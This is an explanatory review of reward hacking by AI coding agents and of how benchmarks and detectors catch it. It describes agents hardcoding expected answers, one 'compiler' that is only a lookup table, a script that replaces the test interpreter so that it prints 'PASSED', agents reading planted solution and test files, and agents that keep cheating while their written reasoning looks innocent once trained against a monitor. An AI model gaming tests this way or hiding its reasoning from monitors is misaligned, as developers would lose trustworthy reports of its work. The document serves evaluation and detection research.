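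The researchers also tried *retrospection*, in which the model reviews the history of its search for signs that it is exploiting the benchmark. When a review followed every improvement in the proxy, the rate of exploitation fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench. Random reviews with a 15% chance at each step lowered the KernelBench rate to 61.5%. Chances of 10% and 20% did not help, so the improvement at 15% may well be due to chance. Retrospection does not change how programs are scored, so the search still selects whatever raises the proxy.

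Selection by score does not always increase this behaviour. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports a search over agents instead of programs. The search repeatedly rewrites the code that surrounds a model and runs its work, and selects the rewritten agents by a numeric grade. The researchers then tested the selected agents on some of the same kernel tasks, which had played no part in the grade, and found that later agents improved the proxy alone less often than earlier ones. The results show that selection on one kind of task can improve behaviour on another, but not which rewrites made the difference.

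### One task with an open and a closed metric

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, ran the same agents twice on one task, first with a metric they could exploit and then with one they could not easily exploit. The task came from an app that checks whether people have memorised the Quran. A program receives an error-filled transcript of a recitation and must identify the verses and split the text between them. If the recording isn't a recitation, the program should decline to answer. The score is the sum of the error rates for these three parts, so lower is better. A program that always declines scores 2.0.

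Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.5, each made three runs of up to an hour or 30 experiments. In the first study, the agents were scored on the same recordings they worked with, and the report on each failure included the correct verse numbers.

All six runs independently found the same general algorithm. Claude stopped after 12 or 13 experiments with an average score of 0.078, and declined to write special cases for the recordings it still got wrong. Codex had only a modest lead after 13 experiments, but it continued for 16 to 30 experiments and reached 0.007. Its final programs contained 19 to 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, while Claude's contained none. One Codex program checked for a particular garbled transcript and returned the stored answer.

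For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues took four steps to make the metric harder to game. They kept 107 of the 258 recordings for a held-out test, removed the correct answers from the failure reports, told both agents about the held-out set, and ran each attempt in a fresh copy of the project. They isolated the attempts because one Codex run had read a Claude run's unfinished solution through the shared version history. Claude had also twice saved advice for future runs in its long-term memory, which could carry a trick from one run to later ones.

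No program from the second study contained stored verse numbers. Codex's programs also generalised well, which the researchers had not expected. On held-out recordings, their combined error in identifying and splitting verses averaged 0.085, compared with 0.121 for Claude's. Codex, which had memorised answers when it could, was therefore also able to write the better general algorithm. The first study's score could not show this because it combined gains from memorising with gains from better algorithms.

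The full composite gave the opposite ranking, 0.251 for Codex and 0.121 for Claude. The held-out set had only two recordings that weren't recitations, and one Codex program mistook one of them for a recitation. That mistake added 0.5 to its score, more than the difference between the agents' averages. A sum of error rates gives each rate the same weight even when one is based on 105 recordings and another on two.

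The same weighting affects the comparison with the app's hand-built program, which scored 0.760 on the held-out recordings. The best Codex program scored 0.079, almost ten times better, but 0.5 of the hand-built program's score also came from one mistaken recording. The hand-built program scored 0.26 on the other two parts, so the Codex program was about three times better at identifying and splitting verses.

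Each agent had only three runs on one task, so the results do not show how either behaves in general. It is unclear which of the four changes stopped the memorising, because they were all made at once. Removing the answers from the reports and scoring on new recordings probably had the most effect, since together they made memorising harder and useless.

### When more search helps

More search improves the target property as long as the score still distinguishes good programs from bad ones. In Kadam's budget curves, the improvement continues for one model but not for two others. The table shows the share of HumanEval+ problems solved on held-out tests as best-of-n drew more samples, along with the change in the issue count that its ranking favoured.

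| Model | 1 sample | 4 | 8 | 16 | Issues per 1,000 lines, 1 → 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.3% | 84.9% | 85.0% | 87.0% | 29.2 → 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.4% | 98.1% | 95.8% | 97.7% | 21.4 → 10.0 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 96.1% | 94.0% | 95.5% | 90.9% | 26.5 → 13.4 |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion | 89.2% | 86.4% | 85.7% | 85.5% | 28.9 → 12.8 |

Both Gemma models' issue counts fell by about half, but their programs also became less correct. The larger model's correctness fell by 5.2 points, or about eight problems out of 164, which is more than the margin of error. The smaller model's fell by 3.7 points, which is just within the margin. Selection may not account for the whole decline, because on the open models best-of-n sampled at a higher *temperature* than the single attempt did, which makes output more varied. With four samples, using the lower temperature raised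 correctness by 0.4 to 1.7 points.

Kadam suggests that a larger pool more often contains a minimal program that passes the visible tests but fails the held-out ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of candidates are correct and the other 10% are shorter programs that skip an edge case. All of them pass the visible tests, but the shorter ones score higher because they have fewer findings. Best-of-n then returns a correct program only if every candidate is correct. The probability of that is 0.9 to the power n, which is 90% for one sample, 66% for four and 19% for 16. The measured declines are far smaller, so such programs must be rare or have only a slight advantage in the ranking.

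The weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, probably gained because more of its attempts were wrong in ways the visible tests could detect. Once nearly all candidates pass those tests, the choice depends on the analysers' findings, and more samples mainly improve those findings.

The kernel searches showed the same pattern over a longer run. The share of tasks with a proxy gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and 57.8 points at step 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the early steps capture most of the legitimate improvements, after which the search increasingly selects changes that help only the proxy. The paper's abstract describes these two figures as the percentage of reward hacking, but that conflicts with the higher rates reported elsewhere in the paper, so the trend is more reliable than the figures themselves. The next section covers *SpecBench* (2026),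 which grew out of this study and examines search on larger programs, alongside other evidence on held-out tests.

In the recitation task, extra search sometimes lowered the error on held-out recordings and sometimes barely changed it. With the metric closed, Claude's two runs of seven and eight experiments had held-out errors of 0.153 and 0.131, while its run of 12 reached 0.080. One Codex run stopped after eight experiments with an error of 0.045 on the recordings it was optimising. The other two ran 20 and 22 experiments and reduced that error to about 0.008. On held-out recordings, however, the three Codex programs had similar errors in identifying and splitting verses, at 0.088, 0.087 and 0.079. Compared with the shortest Codex run, the longer two had less than a fifth of the error on the optimised recordings, but their held-out error was lower by at most about a tenth. These are separate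 runs, not one run measured over time, so some of the variation may be chance.

The optimised score improved in all these cases, whether or not the programs did, so a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop. Developers can decide by saving versions at intervals and scoring them on held-out tests, provided the agent never sees the results. But choosing the final version by its held-out score makes that score part of the selection. Askarbekuly and colleagues used this method to choose the program now running in the app, so they do not present its held-out score of 0.079 as an independent final evaluation.

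## What do held-out tests reveal, and when are they wrong?

Held-out tests can show that a score overstates a program's quality, but not whether the agent cheated or just made mistakes. They can also be wrong. Engineers who audited two leading benchmarks for coding agents found many hidden tests that reject correct programs.

### Single features and combinations

In May 2026, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues followed their kernel study with *SpecBench*, in which agents build whole programs from a written specification. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines).

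The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests check the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows. A held-out test would join two tables, group the result by a column from one of them and then filter the groups. The specification tells the agent that users will combine features, so a program that follows it should pass both kinds of test. The researchers measure

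gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

A program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 70% of the held-out ones therefore has a gap of 28 percentage points.

The researchers ran three coding agents about 2,000 times in all. Codex used GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode used a range of models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. In most set-ups, the final programs passed nearly all the visible tests but far fewer of the held-out ones. Claude Code's average gap, for example, was roughly 43 to 48 points. Newer models have replaced most of these, so the gaps may be smaller today.

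### Task size, model and search

The worst gap was 21 points on tasks with a reference solution of under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks with one of more than 25,000 lines.

Zhao and colleagues measured the trend at the 90th percentile of the gap, the value that only one run in ten exceeds. It rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The paper's abstract gives 28 points and does not mention that the figure describes the worst runs. The average gap also grows, but the 27-point figure does not apply to it. The fit has an R² of 0.21, so length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

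The design of the tasks may explain part of the trend. The number of visible tests hardly changes with program size, so each test must cover far more code in a large program.

| Length of reference solution | Tasks | Average lines | Visible tests per task | Held-out tests per task | Lines per visible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 102 | 96 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 80 | 209 |
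| Over 25,000 lines | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 99 | 844 |

Programming language also varies with task size. Seven of the nine small tasks use Python, while the large ones use C or, in one case, Go. C programs are easier to break in ways that affect several features at once, so language could explain some of the apparent effect of size.

Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and held-out scores. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found that visible scores were almost the same for all of them while held-out scores rose with MMLU. Even the best models had a gap. The weaker models ran in a different agent from Codex and Claude Code, so the comparison is partly between agents.

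The researchers also compared three search strategies for choosing which version of a program to develop next. *AIDE* explores several branches and extends the version with the highest visible score. *Linear* keeps revising a single version, and *Autoresearch* does the same but returns the best version it has had. No strategy was safest for every agent. Codex had its highest held-out score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, whereas OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. Claude Code's gap was similar with all three.

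Longer searches did not reliably close the gap either. The typical gap stayed above zero, and the worst gaps often grew. This is consistent with the kernel searches, in which later steps increasingly improved only the proxy.

### Does a gap mean that the model cheated?

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap" and treat any positive value as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests. Their own examples suggest that a positive value can have other meanings too. Three of the four programs below are meant to be C compilers.

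| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap (points) | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table posing as a compiler | 97% | 0% | 97 | Only returns stored answers |
| Real compiler from the same search | 53% | 43% | 10 | Incomplete |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 | Features do not work together |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 | Accepts invalid programs |

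Only the lookup table is a clear case of gaming. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looks up each input and returns the stored result. Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines. AIDE selected the lookup table because its visible score was higher, although it was useless for any other program.

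The database has a large gap without any cheating. The agent wrote separate code for each feature, and each piece passed its own tests. But the pieces did not share information about columns, so the program could not group rows by a column from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues accept that this was not deliberate. When they sorted a wider set of programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare, and failures to combine features or handle unusual inputs were much more common.

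Claude's C Compiler has a gap even though nobody optimised it against the visible tests in SpecBench. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, using a standard suite of more than 900 C programs to check the work. That suite checks that valid programs run correctly but not that a compiler rejects invalid ones. Of the 299 held-out tests, 61 contain an error that a compiler should report, such as a function call with too many arguments, and Claude's compiler silently accepts most of them. It handles over 97% of the valid combinations correctly. If that rate applies to all 238 valid programs, at least 43 of its 50 failures are invalid programs. The held-out tests found a real fault, but it arose because the developers' tests didn't cover invalid programs.

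Mistakes alone, without any cheating, could produce the pattern across models. Suppose an agent keeps fixing its program until every visible test passes, and each feature then works in a new combination with probability p. If the features fail independently, a held-out test that combines five of them passes with probability p⁵. A stronger model with p = 0.95 passes 77% of such tests, which leaves a gap of 23 points between its visible and held-out scores. A weaker model with p = 0.85 passes 44% and has a gap of 56 points. If tests of larger programs combine ten features, the gaps grow to 40 and 80 points.

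When every model passes nearly all the visible tests, a model's gap is roughly 100 minus its held-out score, so a larger gap only means that the model wrote a less correct program. The finding that weaker models have larger gaps is therefore little evidence of how honest they are.

Zhao and colleagues also added tests of combined features to the visible set. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely moved on several other tasks. They conclude that better tests help an agent that has the skill but lacks the feedback, and can backfire when the task is too hard for it. That is evidence against gaming as the main cause, but the size of the gap alone is hard to interpret here because harder visible tests can shrink it by lowering the visible score, even if the program is no better.

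A small gap doesn't rule out cheating, because a trick that defeats the test runner would raise both scores equally. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a scripted agent that replaces the Python interpreter with a script that prints "PASSED". Under the benchmark's original set-up, in which the hidden tests ran in the agent's workspace, the agent got full marks without changing a line of the project's code. A gap of zero can also mean that the code doesn't work at all, as with some compilers in SpecBench that failed both sets of tests.

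Khalifa and colleagues used a judge model to identify cheating rather than treating a failed held-out test as proof of it. On the EvilGenie benchmark, judge models detected gaming better than held-out tests did. If the held-out tests are sound, a lower score on them is enough to show that the visible score overstates quality. Showing that the model gamed the score requires evidence from the program or the agent's record of work, such as stored outputs or code that recognises a particular test.

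### How precise is a held-out score?

Held-out tests are only a sample of the ways people could use a program, so a pass rate on them is an estimate. SpecBench has an average of 93 per task. If a program passes 80% of 93 independent tests, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 93) = 0.041

or about 4 points. The 95% interval then runs from roughly 72% to 88%.

Tests of the same program are rarely independent, though. One faulty routine for finding columns can make a database fail every query that joins tables. If tests come in groups of m, and the results of two tests in the same group have a correlation of ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of

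1 + (m − 1)ρ

With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the standard error is multiplied by √3. The table applies these assumed values to a score of 80% on the smallest, average and largest sets of held-out tests in SpecBench.

| Held-out tests | Standard error if independent (points) | Standard error in correlated groups of five (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 12.1 | 20.9 |
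| 93 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| 299 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

The set with 11 tests belongs to the database task, one of the main examples in SpecBench. Each test is worth 9 points, so the gap's fall from 35 to 9 points amounts to about three tests.

None of this casts much doubt on whether the gap exists, since an average of more than 40 points over 30 tasks is far too large to be chance. Comparisons between gaps are less reliable. Claude Code's results under the three search strategies differ by only about five points, which could easily be noise. More tests would make the estimate for each program more precise, but comparing agents in general also takes more runs and more tasks, because extra tests of one compiler don't show how an agent would do with a spreadsheet.

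### Tests that reject correct programs

A standard error also doesn't cover faults in the tests. Zhao and colleagues checked that a reference solution passes every test in SpecBench, which proves that a program can pass them but not that every correct program will. The tests in SWE-bench also come with a human fix that passes them, yet many turned out to be unfair.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 partly to remove such tests. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they found. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks to have a serious flaw in the tests or the description.

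| Main fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour that the task does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

In one task, taken from an issue for the Pylint analyser, the agent must make Python's type hints appear in the class diagrams that the tool draws. The human developer added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name, but the issue never mentions it. An agent that makes the type hints appear but names its helper `read_annotation`, or doesn't write a helper, fails with an import error before any test checks a diagram.

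A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, has the second fault in the table. The original change fixed three problems with one function, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that problem but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which were chosen because o3 often failed them. Unfair tests make a model fail, so this choice would also pick out many tasks with unfair tests. The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the full 500. If the reviewers were right, this is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks.

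OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark, partly because of these tests and partly because models could recall some of the fixes (a later section covers the evidence). It instead recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and adds written requirements to each issue.

Five months later OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents investigated each task's code and a researcher made the final decision. That review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so both would miss any broken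 tasks among them.

"Broken" tasks can make scores too low or too high. Scores are lowered when tests are too strict, or when task descriptions are misleading or leave out requirements that the tests enforce. Other tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose insufficient checking as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-led review.

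Models can also pass some broken tasks. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but no model could have exceeded 70% if 30% of the tasks were impossible. Excluding tasks whose tests check too little, the engineers counted 24.7% of the benchmark as broken. If all of these were impossible, the highest possible score would be 75.3%, so the best model must have passed at least 5% of all the tasks despite a fault that should count against a correct solution. It may have worked out the missing details from nearby code, guessed them or remembered them.

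### Requirements that the task never states

Many of these faults come from confusing hidden test instances with hidden requirements. *Relic* (2026) states the rule as "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be". An unusual JSON file is a fair hidden test if the specification asks for a program that reads every valid JSON file. But if the specification asks for JSON and CSV support, a test that requires YAML is unfair because the agent had no way to know YAML was needed.

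The boundary is less clear in practice, since people leave out requirements that they expect any reader to infer. *TestJack* (2026) classes a requirement as ambiguous if it is not in the task description and more than half of the models skip it, and does not count it against them. But models can share a misreading, so this rule may excuse them from some requirements that a careful developer would have met.

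To estimate how common unfair tests are across a whole benchmark, Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two judge models read each task's description and tests and assess whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task counted as *overspecified*, meaning that its tests require more than its description does, only if both judges flagged it. On 206 set-aside tasks with known answers, the judges flagged 89% of the overspecified tasks and 4% of the sound ones. The tasks were mostly clear cases, so accuracy on borderline ones could be lower.

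The judges flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The top 30 systems on the Verified leaderboard solved an average of 31% of its flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. Flagged tasks could be harder, but the difference remained above 50 percentage points when Aggarwal and Hu compared tasks of similar difficulty.

They then checked whether the systems' failed patches were really wrong by having Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of flagged tasks, changing only requirements that the description left open. One flagged task is to fix a date field in the web framework Django that crashes when someone submits a very large year. The original test requires the program to return the text "0-0-0", which the description never mentions. A patch that stops the crash and returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, would fail that test.

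The loosened tests still had to reject the unfixed code and accept both the human fix and the patches that had already passed. Of 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour, 61% now passed. Looser tests accept more patches even when the originals were fair, so Aggarwal and Hu also forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of the failed patches now passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks, and they found on inspection that many had missed part of the problem. The 61% is therefore an upper bound on the share of the 2,186 failed patches that were correct. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so the experiment is not a fully independent check of their verdicts.

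The 95% interval around 61% is 52% to 69%. Aggarwal and Hu calculated it by resampling whole tasks, because patches for the same task face the same tests and tend to pass or fail together. If the 2,186 patches were independent, the interval would be about 59% to 63%. The actual interval is about as wide as 130 independent patches would give.

Unfair tests may also have inflated the gap METR found between test results and maintainers' decisions, because METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected. The size of this effect is unclear, since a patch that passes loosened tests may still be too badly written to merge.

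### Repairing the tasks

An obvious fix is to tell the agent what the tests require, but this can give away the solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) proposes revealing a new name only if the reference code defines it and the tests use it, or the tests define it and the reference code uses it. A test can't depend on the name of any other new function, so the agent doesn't need it. For a task that adds language detection to the automation tool Ansible, the short hint gives the new function's name, file and arguments. A fuller hint, 13 times as long, also explains which command to run, which language settings to prefer and which error to raise. This gives away much of the design.

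On 131 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, this rule revealed an average of 1.2 names per task, compared with 17.2 under a rule modelled on the benchmark's own hints. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 91 tasks with the short list and between 92 and 95 with each of three longer lists. With one attempt per task, a difference of four tasks could be chance. The rule reveals only names, so it would not help with the Django task, where the agent has to guess a value that the tests require.

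Dan and colleagues revised all of SWE-Bench Pro in October 2026 and found tests with unstated requirements in 141 of the 731 tasks. They repaired 119, mostly by adding a short statement of what the tests already enforced. For example, one task's tests required the program to report an application's name as "Sample", but the instructions implied "Sample.app", so the new text says to remove the ending. They discarded the other 22 because the tests depended on details of the human solution, and stating those details would have given the solution away. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, had to solve each revised task from the new text alone.

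In total, they repaired or discarded 480 tasks, or 66% of the benchmark. More than 220 of the repairs changed only the files that run the tests, for instance to stop unrelated tests from using up memory, so the total is not a count of wrong verdicts. On the 642 tasks that remain, which now have fair tests, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% and the weakest of eleven systems scores 87.2%. These models are newer than those in OpenAI's audit, so the repairs do not explain all of the rise from 80.3%.

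### Do faulty tests change the rankings?

A fault that lowers every system's score by the same amount leaves the ranking intact. If all the patches that passed the loosened tests counted as correct, each of the top 30 systems on SWE-bench Verified would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks. Only the differences between those gains, at most 27 tasks or 5.4 percentage points, could affect the ranking. Even so, 28 of the 30 systems would change places, by up to ten ranks, because their scores are so close.

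Tests that are too weak cause the opposite error by accepting wrong patches. *SWE-ABS* (2026) generated plausible but wrong patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, then wrote new tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches, about one in five, and lowered the scores of the top five systems by an average of 14.6 points. All 30 leading systems changed rank, and the one in first place fell to fifth. The overall order stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some of the new tests may be too strict, which would make the correction too large.

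The two corrections are similar in size but opposite in direction, so a total score could be about right even if the tests misjudge many individual patches.

According to *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026), a leaderboard can rank two neighbouring systems only if the difference between their scores exceeds both the statistical error from a limited number of tasks and the error from faulty tests. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 99.4% to 99.1%, a difference of two tasks that two faulty tests could erase.

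## How else can a gamed score be detected?

Held-out tests cannot distinguish cheating from honest mistakes, so researchers also look for the cheating itself, or for signs that the score no longer ranks programs by quality.

| Method | What it observes | What it can miss | How well researchers have checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | The program, or the agent's record of work | Subtle exploits | People reviewed mostly the cases it flagged |
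| File check | Changes to the test files | Cheating inside the program | People reviewed every alert |
| Planted files | Access to files placed as bait | Every other exploit | The log is exact, but its meaning needs interpretation |
| Correlation with quality | Whether the score still ranks programs correctly | A loss of quality that affects all programs equally | One small experiment outside coding |

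### Judge models and file checks

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared a judge model, a file check and held-out tests as ways to detect cheating. The researchers adapted 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench to make cheating easy. Each agent worked in a folder with the problem, most of its tests and the script that ran them, and could edit everything there. The researchers held out 30% of the tests, up to ten. They tested Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

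Nine of the problems were ambiguous because their tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the description. On the other 145, Codex cheated by writing expected answers into its program in 0.7% of runs, and Claude Code did so in 2.1%. On the ambiguous problems, Codex did so in four of nine runs and Claude Code in three of nine.

The judge read only the problem and the final program. On the clear problems, GPT-5, as the judge, caught every confirmed hack and raised one false alarm. But the reported rates imply that the runs used to test the judges included only four such hacks, and a judge that catches half of all hacks would catch all four about 6% of the time. Over all 308 runs, GPT-5 missed two of 12 hacks. It may have missed more, because people reviewed the flagged programs and only a sample of the rest.

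The held-out tests were a less reliable guide. Across the three agents, 14 programs passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Seven of these had cheated, three used a rule of thumb that worked for only some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's rule-of-thumb programs passed all the tests. Two of its three programs with stored answers on clear problems failed even the visible tests, so checking only programs that passed those tests would have missed them. Gabor and colleagues found that held-out tests added very little to what the judge detected.

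This is compatible with the large held-out gaps in SpecBench. EvilGenie draws its held-out tests at random from the same set as the visible ones. If a problem has 40 tests, ten of them held out, and only one test exposes a particular bug, that test has a one-in-four chance of being held out. Otherwise the agent sees the failure and can fix it. SpecBench's held-out tests combine features, so they find many more faults. Most of these are honest mistakes, which a judge looking for cheating should not flag.

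The file check raised six alerts, all for Gemini. In five cases, Gemini deleted the test files after its program had passed, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it edited the test script, but its program was also correct under the original script. So none of the six alerts identified a score raised by cheating. The check also misses answers stored in the program.

False alarms matter more when cheating is rare. Gabor and colleagues cite a METR study in which GPT-5 cheated in 18 of 789 runs. The judge missed 16.7% of the hacks and had a false-alarm rate of 4.6%. At those rates, the judge would correctly flag about 15 of these runs and wrongly flag about 35, so only three flags in ten would be correct. A developer who reported the share of flagged runs as the cheating rate would overstate it almost threefold.

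### A detector for faster code

GSO, a benchmark in which agents speed up real software projects, gives its judge more information. A patch succeeds if the program still passes its tests and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speed-up. An agent can sometimes meet both conditions by removing a feature that the tests don't cover, or by getting the benchmark to time a different copy of the code.

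GSO's detector gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a short rubric on what counts as a genuine improvement. GPT-5 assesses each patch several times, and the detector uses the majority verdict.

The detector flagged an average of 30% of attempts across the models tested. On average, 18% of attempts were flagged but still passed the correctness tests, and the share was up to 30% for models such as o3. Most of these did not speed up the code enough to count as successes. At the 95% threshold, flagged patches made up only 1–5% of attempts, but removing them still moved o3 from second place to sixth.

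GSO's developers refined the detector by checking hundreds of flagged patches by hand. This helps reduce false alarms, but it doesn't reveal what the detector missed. Similarly, taking a majority vote reduces random errors but not mistakes that GPT-5 makes every time.

### Comparing outputs in groups

A judge may recognise cheating more easily when it can compare several outputs. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested this on 517 records of coding conversations, 268 of which contained a hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the records, with instructions to make the cheating subtle, and three software engineers reviewed them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when given one record at a time and 63% when given records in groups.

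The paper sometimes describes these scores as the share of hacks detected, but they are macro F1 scores. F1 combines precision P, the share of flags that are correct, with recall R, the share of hacks that the judge catches:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The macro score averages the F1 for hacked records and the F1 for honest ones. With this benchmark's mix of records, a judge that never raised a false alarm would score 45% by catching about 12% of the hacks, and 63% by catching about 35%. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged records one at a time, it raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks.

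Groups helped most when they contained few hacks. As the share of honest records fell from 90% to 25%, judges became worse at identifying the kind of hack. This is a problem for monitoring training, because once a model has learned an exploit, most of the programs in a group may use it.

Judges recognised test tampering much more often than the use of leaked information. They also tended to excuse a hack if the user in the record had accepted the result or the agent had been open about what it did. Deshpande and colleagues used conversations averaging 26 turns, whereas EvilGenie's judges read one short program, which probably explains much of the difference between their results. Newer judges may do better in both settings.

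A judge can also read the agent's reasoning. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which this caught substantially more hacks than reading the agent's actions alone. But when the researchers strongly trained the agents to avoid the judge's objections, the agents kept cheating while their written reasoning looked innocent. Jarmak warns that a developer can cause a similar problem without training by rerunning an agent until the judge raises no objection, which is best-of-n selection on the judge's verdict.

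### Planted evidence

Judges have to interpret what an agent did, which introduces uncertainty. Researchers can avoid some of it by planting an opportunity to cheat and recording whether the agent takes it. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) added a folder to each of 89 command-line tasks. The folder contained the reference solution and the grading tests, as if someone had left them there by accident. Monitoring software logged every attempt to read or change these files.

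A flag therefore proves that the agent accessed the files, without relying on a judge's opinion. Whether the access broke a rule depends on the instructions. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid reading them. In one run without further instructions, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. If the prompt had forbidden reading the folder, the same access would have been a clear violation.

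The rates are lower bounds because the log covers only the planted files. If 15 of 86 agents open the folder and five others exploit a different weakness, the recorded rate is 17%, but the true rate is 23%. The lower bound applies only to the altered tasks, because some agents that opened the folder might not have cheated on the original tasks, which offered no such opportunity.

Roth and colleagues ran five models with no extra instruction and with four increasingly specific instructions. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

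| Model | No instruction | Avoid any vulnerability | Avoid any information leak | Do not access solutions or tests | Do not read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

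The most general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini's rate rose by 12 points, though with fewer than 90 runs per condition the increase could be due to chance. More specific instructions worked much better, but a developer can give them only after finding the weakness. Even then, an agent may interpret them narrowly. One GLM-5.2 agent that was told not to read the folder's contents reasoned that it might still be allowed to run the files.

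Agents accessed the files more often on harder tasks. Half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of a run, which suggests that many agents found the files while looking around rather than after an honest attempt had failed.

An earlier study, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), used the same method in text-based games. As before, forbidding hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost had little effect. In a series of games with a shared memory, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

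How often a model used one exploit was a poor guide to how often it used another. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited a planted bug in 28% of trials. GLM-5.1 opened a hidden solution in 10% of trials but read its opponent's private instructions in 60%. A planted test therefore measures how readily a model uses one kind of opportunity, and researchers need to test several kinds to estimate its general tendency to exploit them.

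### Tracking the relationship between score and quality

A developer can also look for signs of gaming across many programs, by measuring whether those with higher scores are still better. This requires an independent measure of quality, such as ratings from experts who don't see the score. If program i has score sᵢ and quality qᵢ, and s̄ and q̄ are the averages, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(qᵢ − q̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(qᵢ − q̄)²]

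A *rolling correlation* repeats this calculation on the most recent programs as training or search continues. The invented series below uses windows of five programs.

| Window | Scores | Quality | Average score | Average quality | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 40, 55, 60, 75, 80 | 60 | 62 | 0.99 |
| Middle | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 60, 50, 75, 60, 80 | 70 | 65 | 0.65 |
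| Late | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 55, 70, 50, 65, 60 | 80 | 60 | 0.10 |

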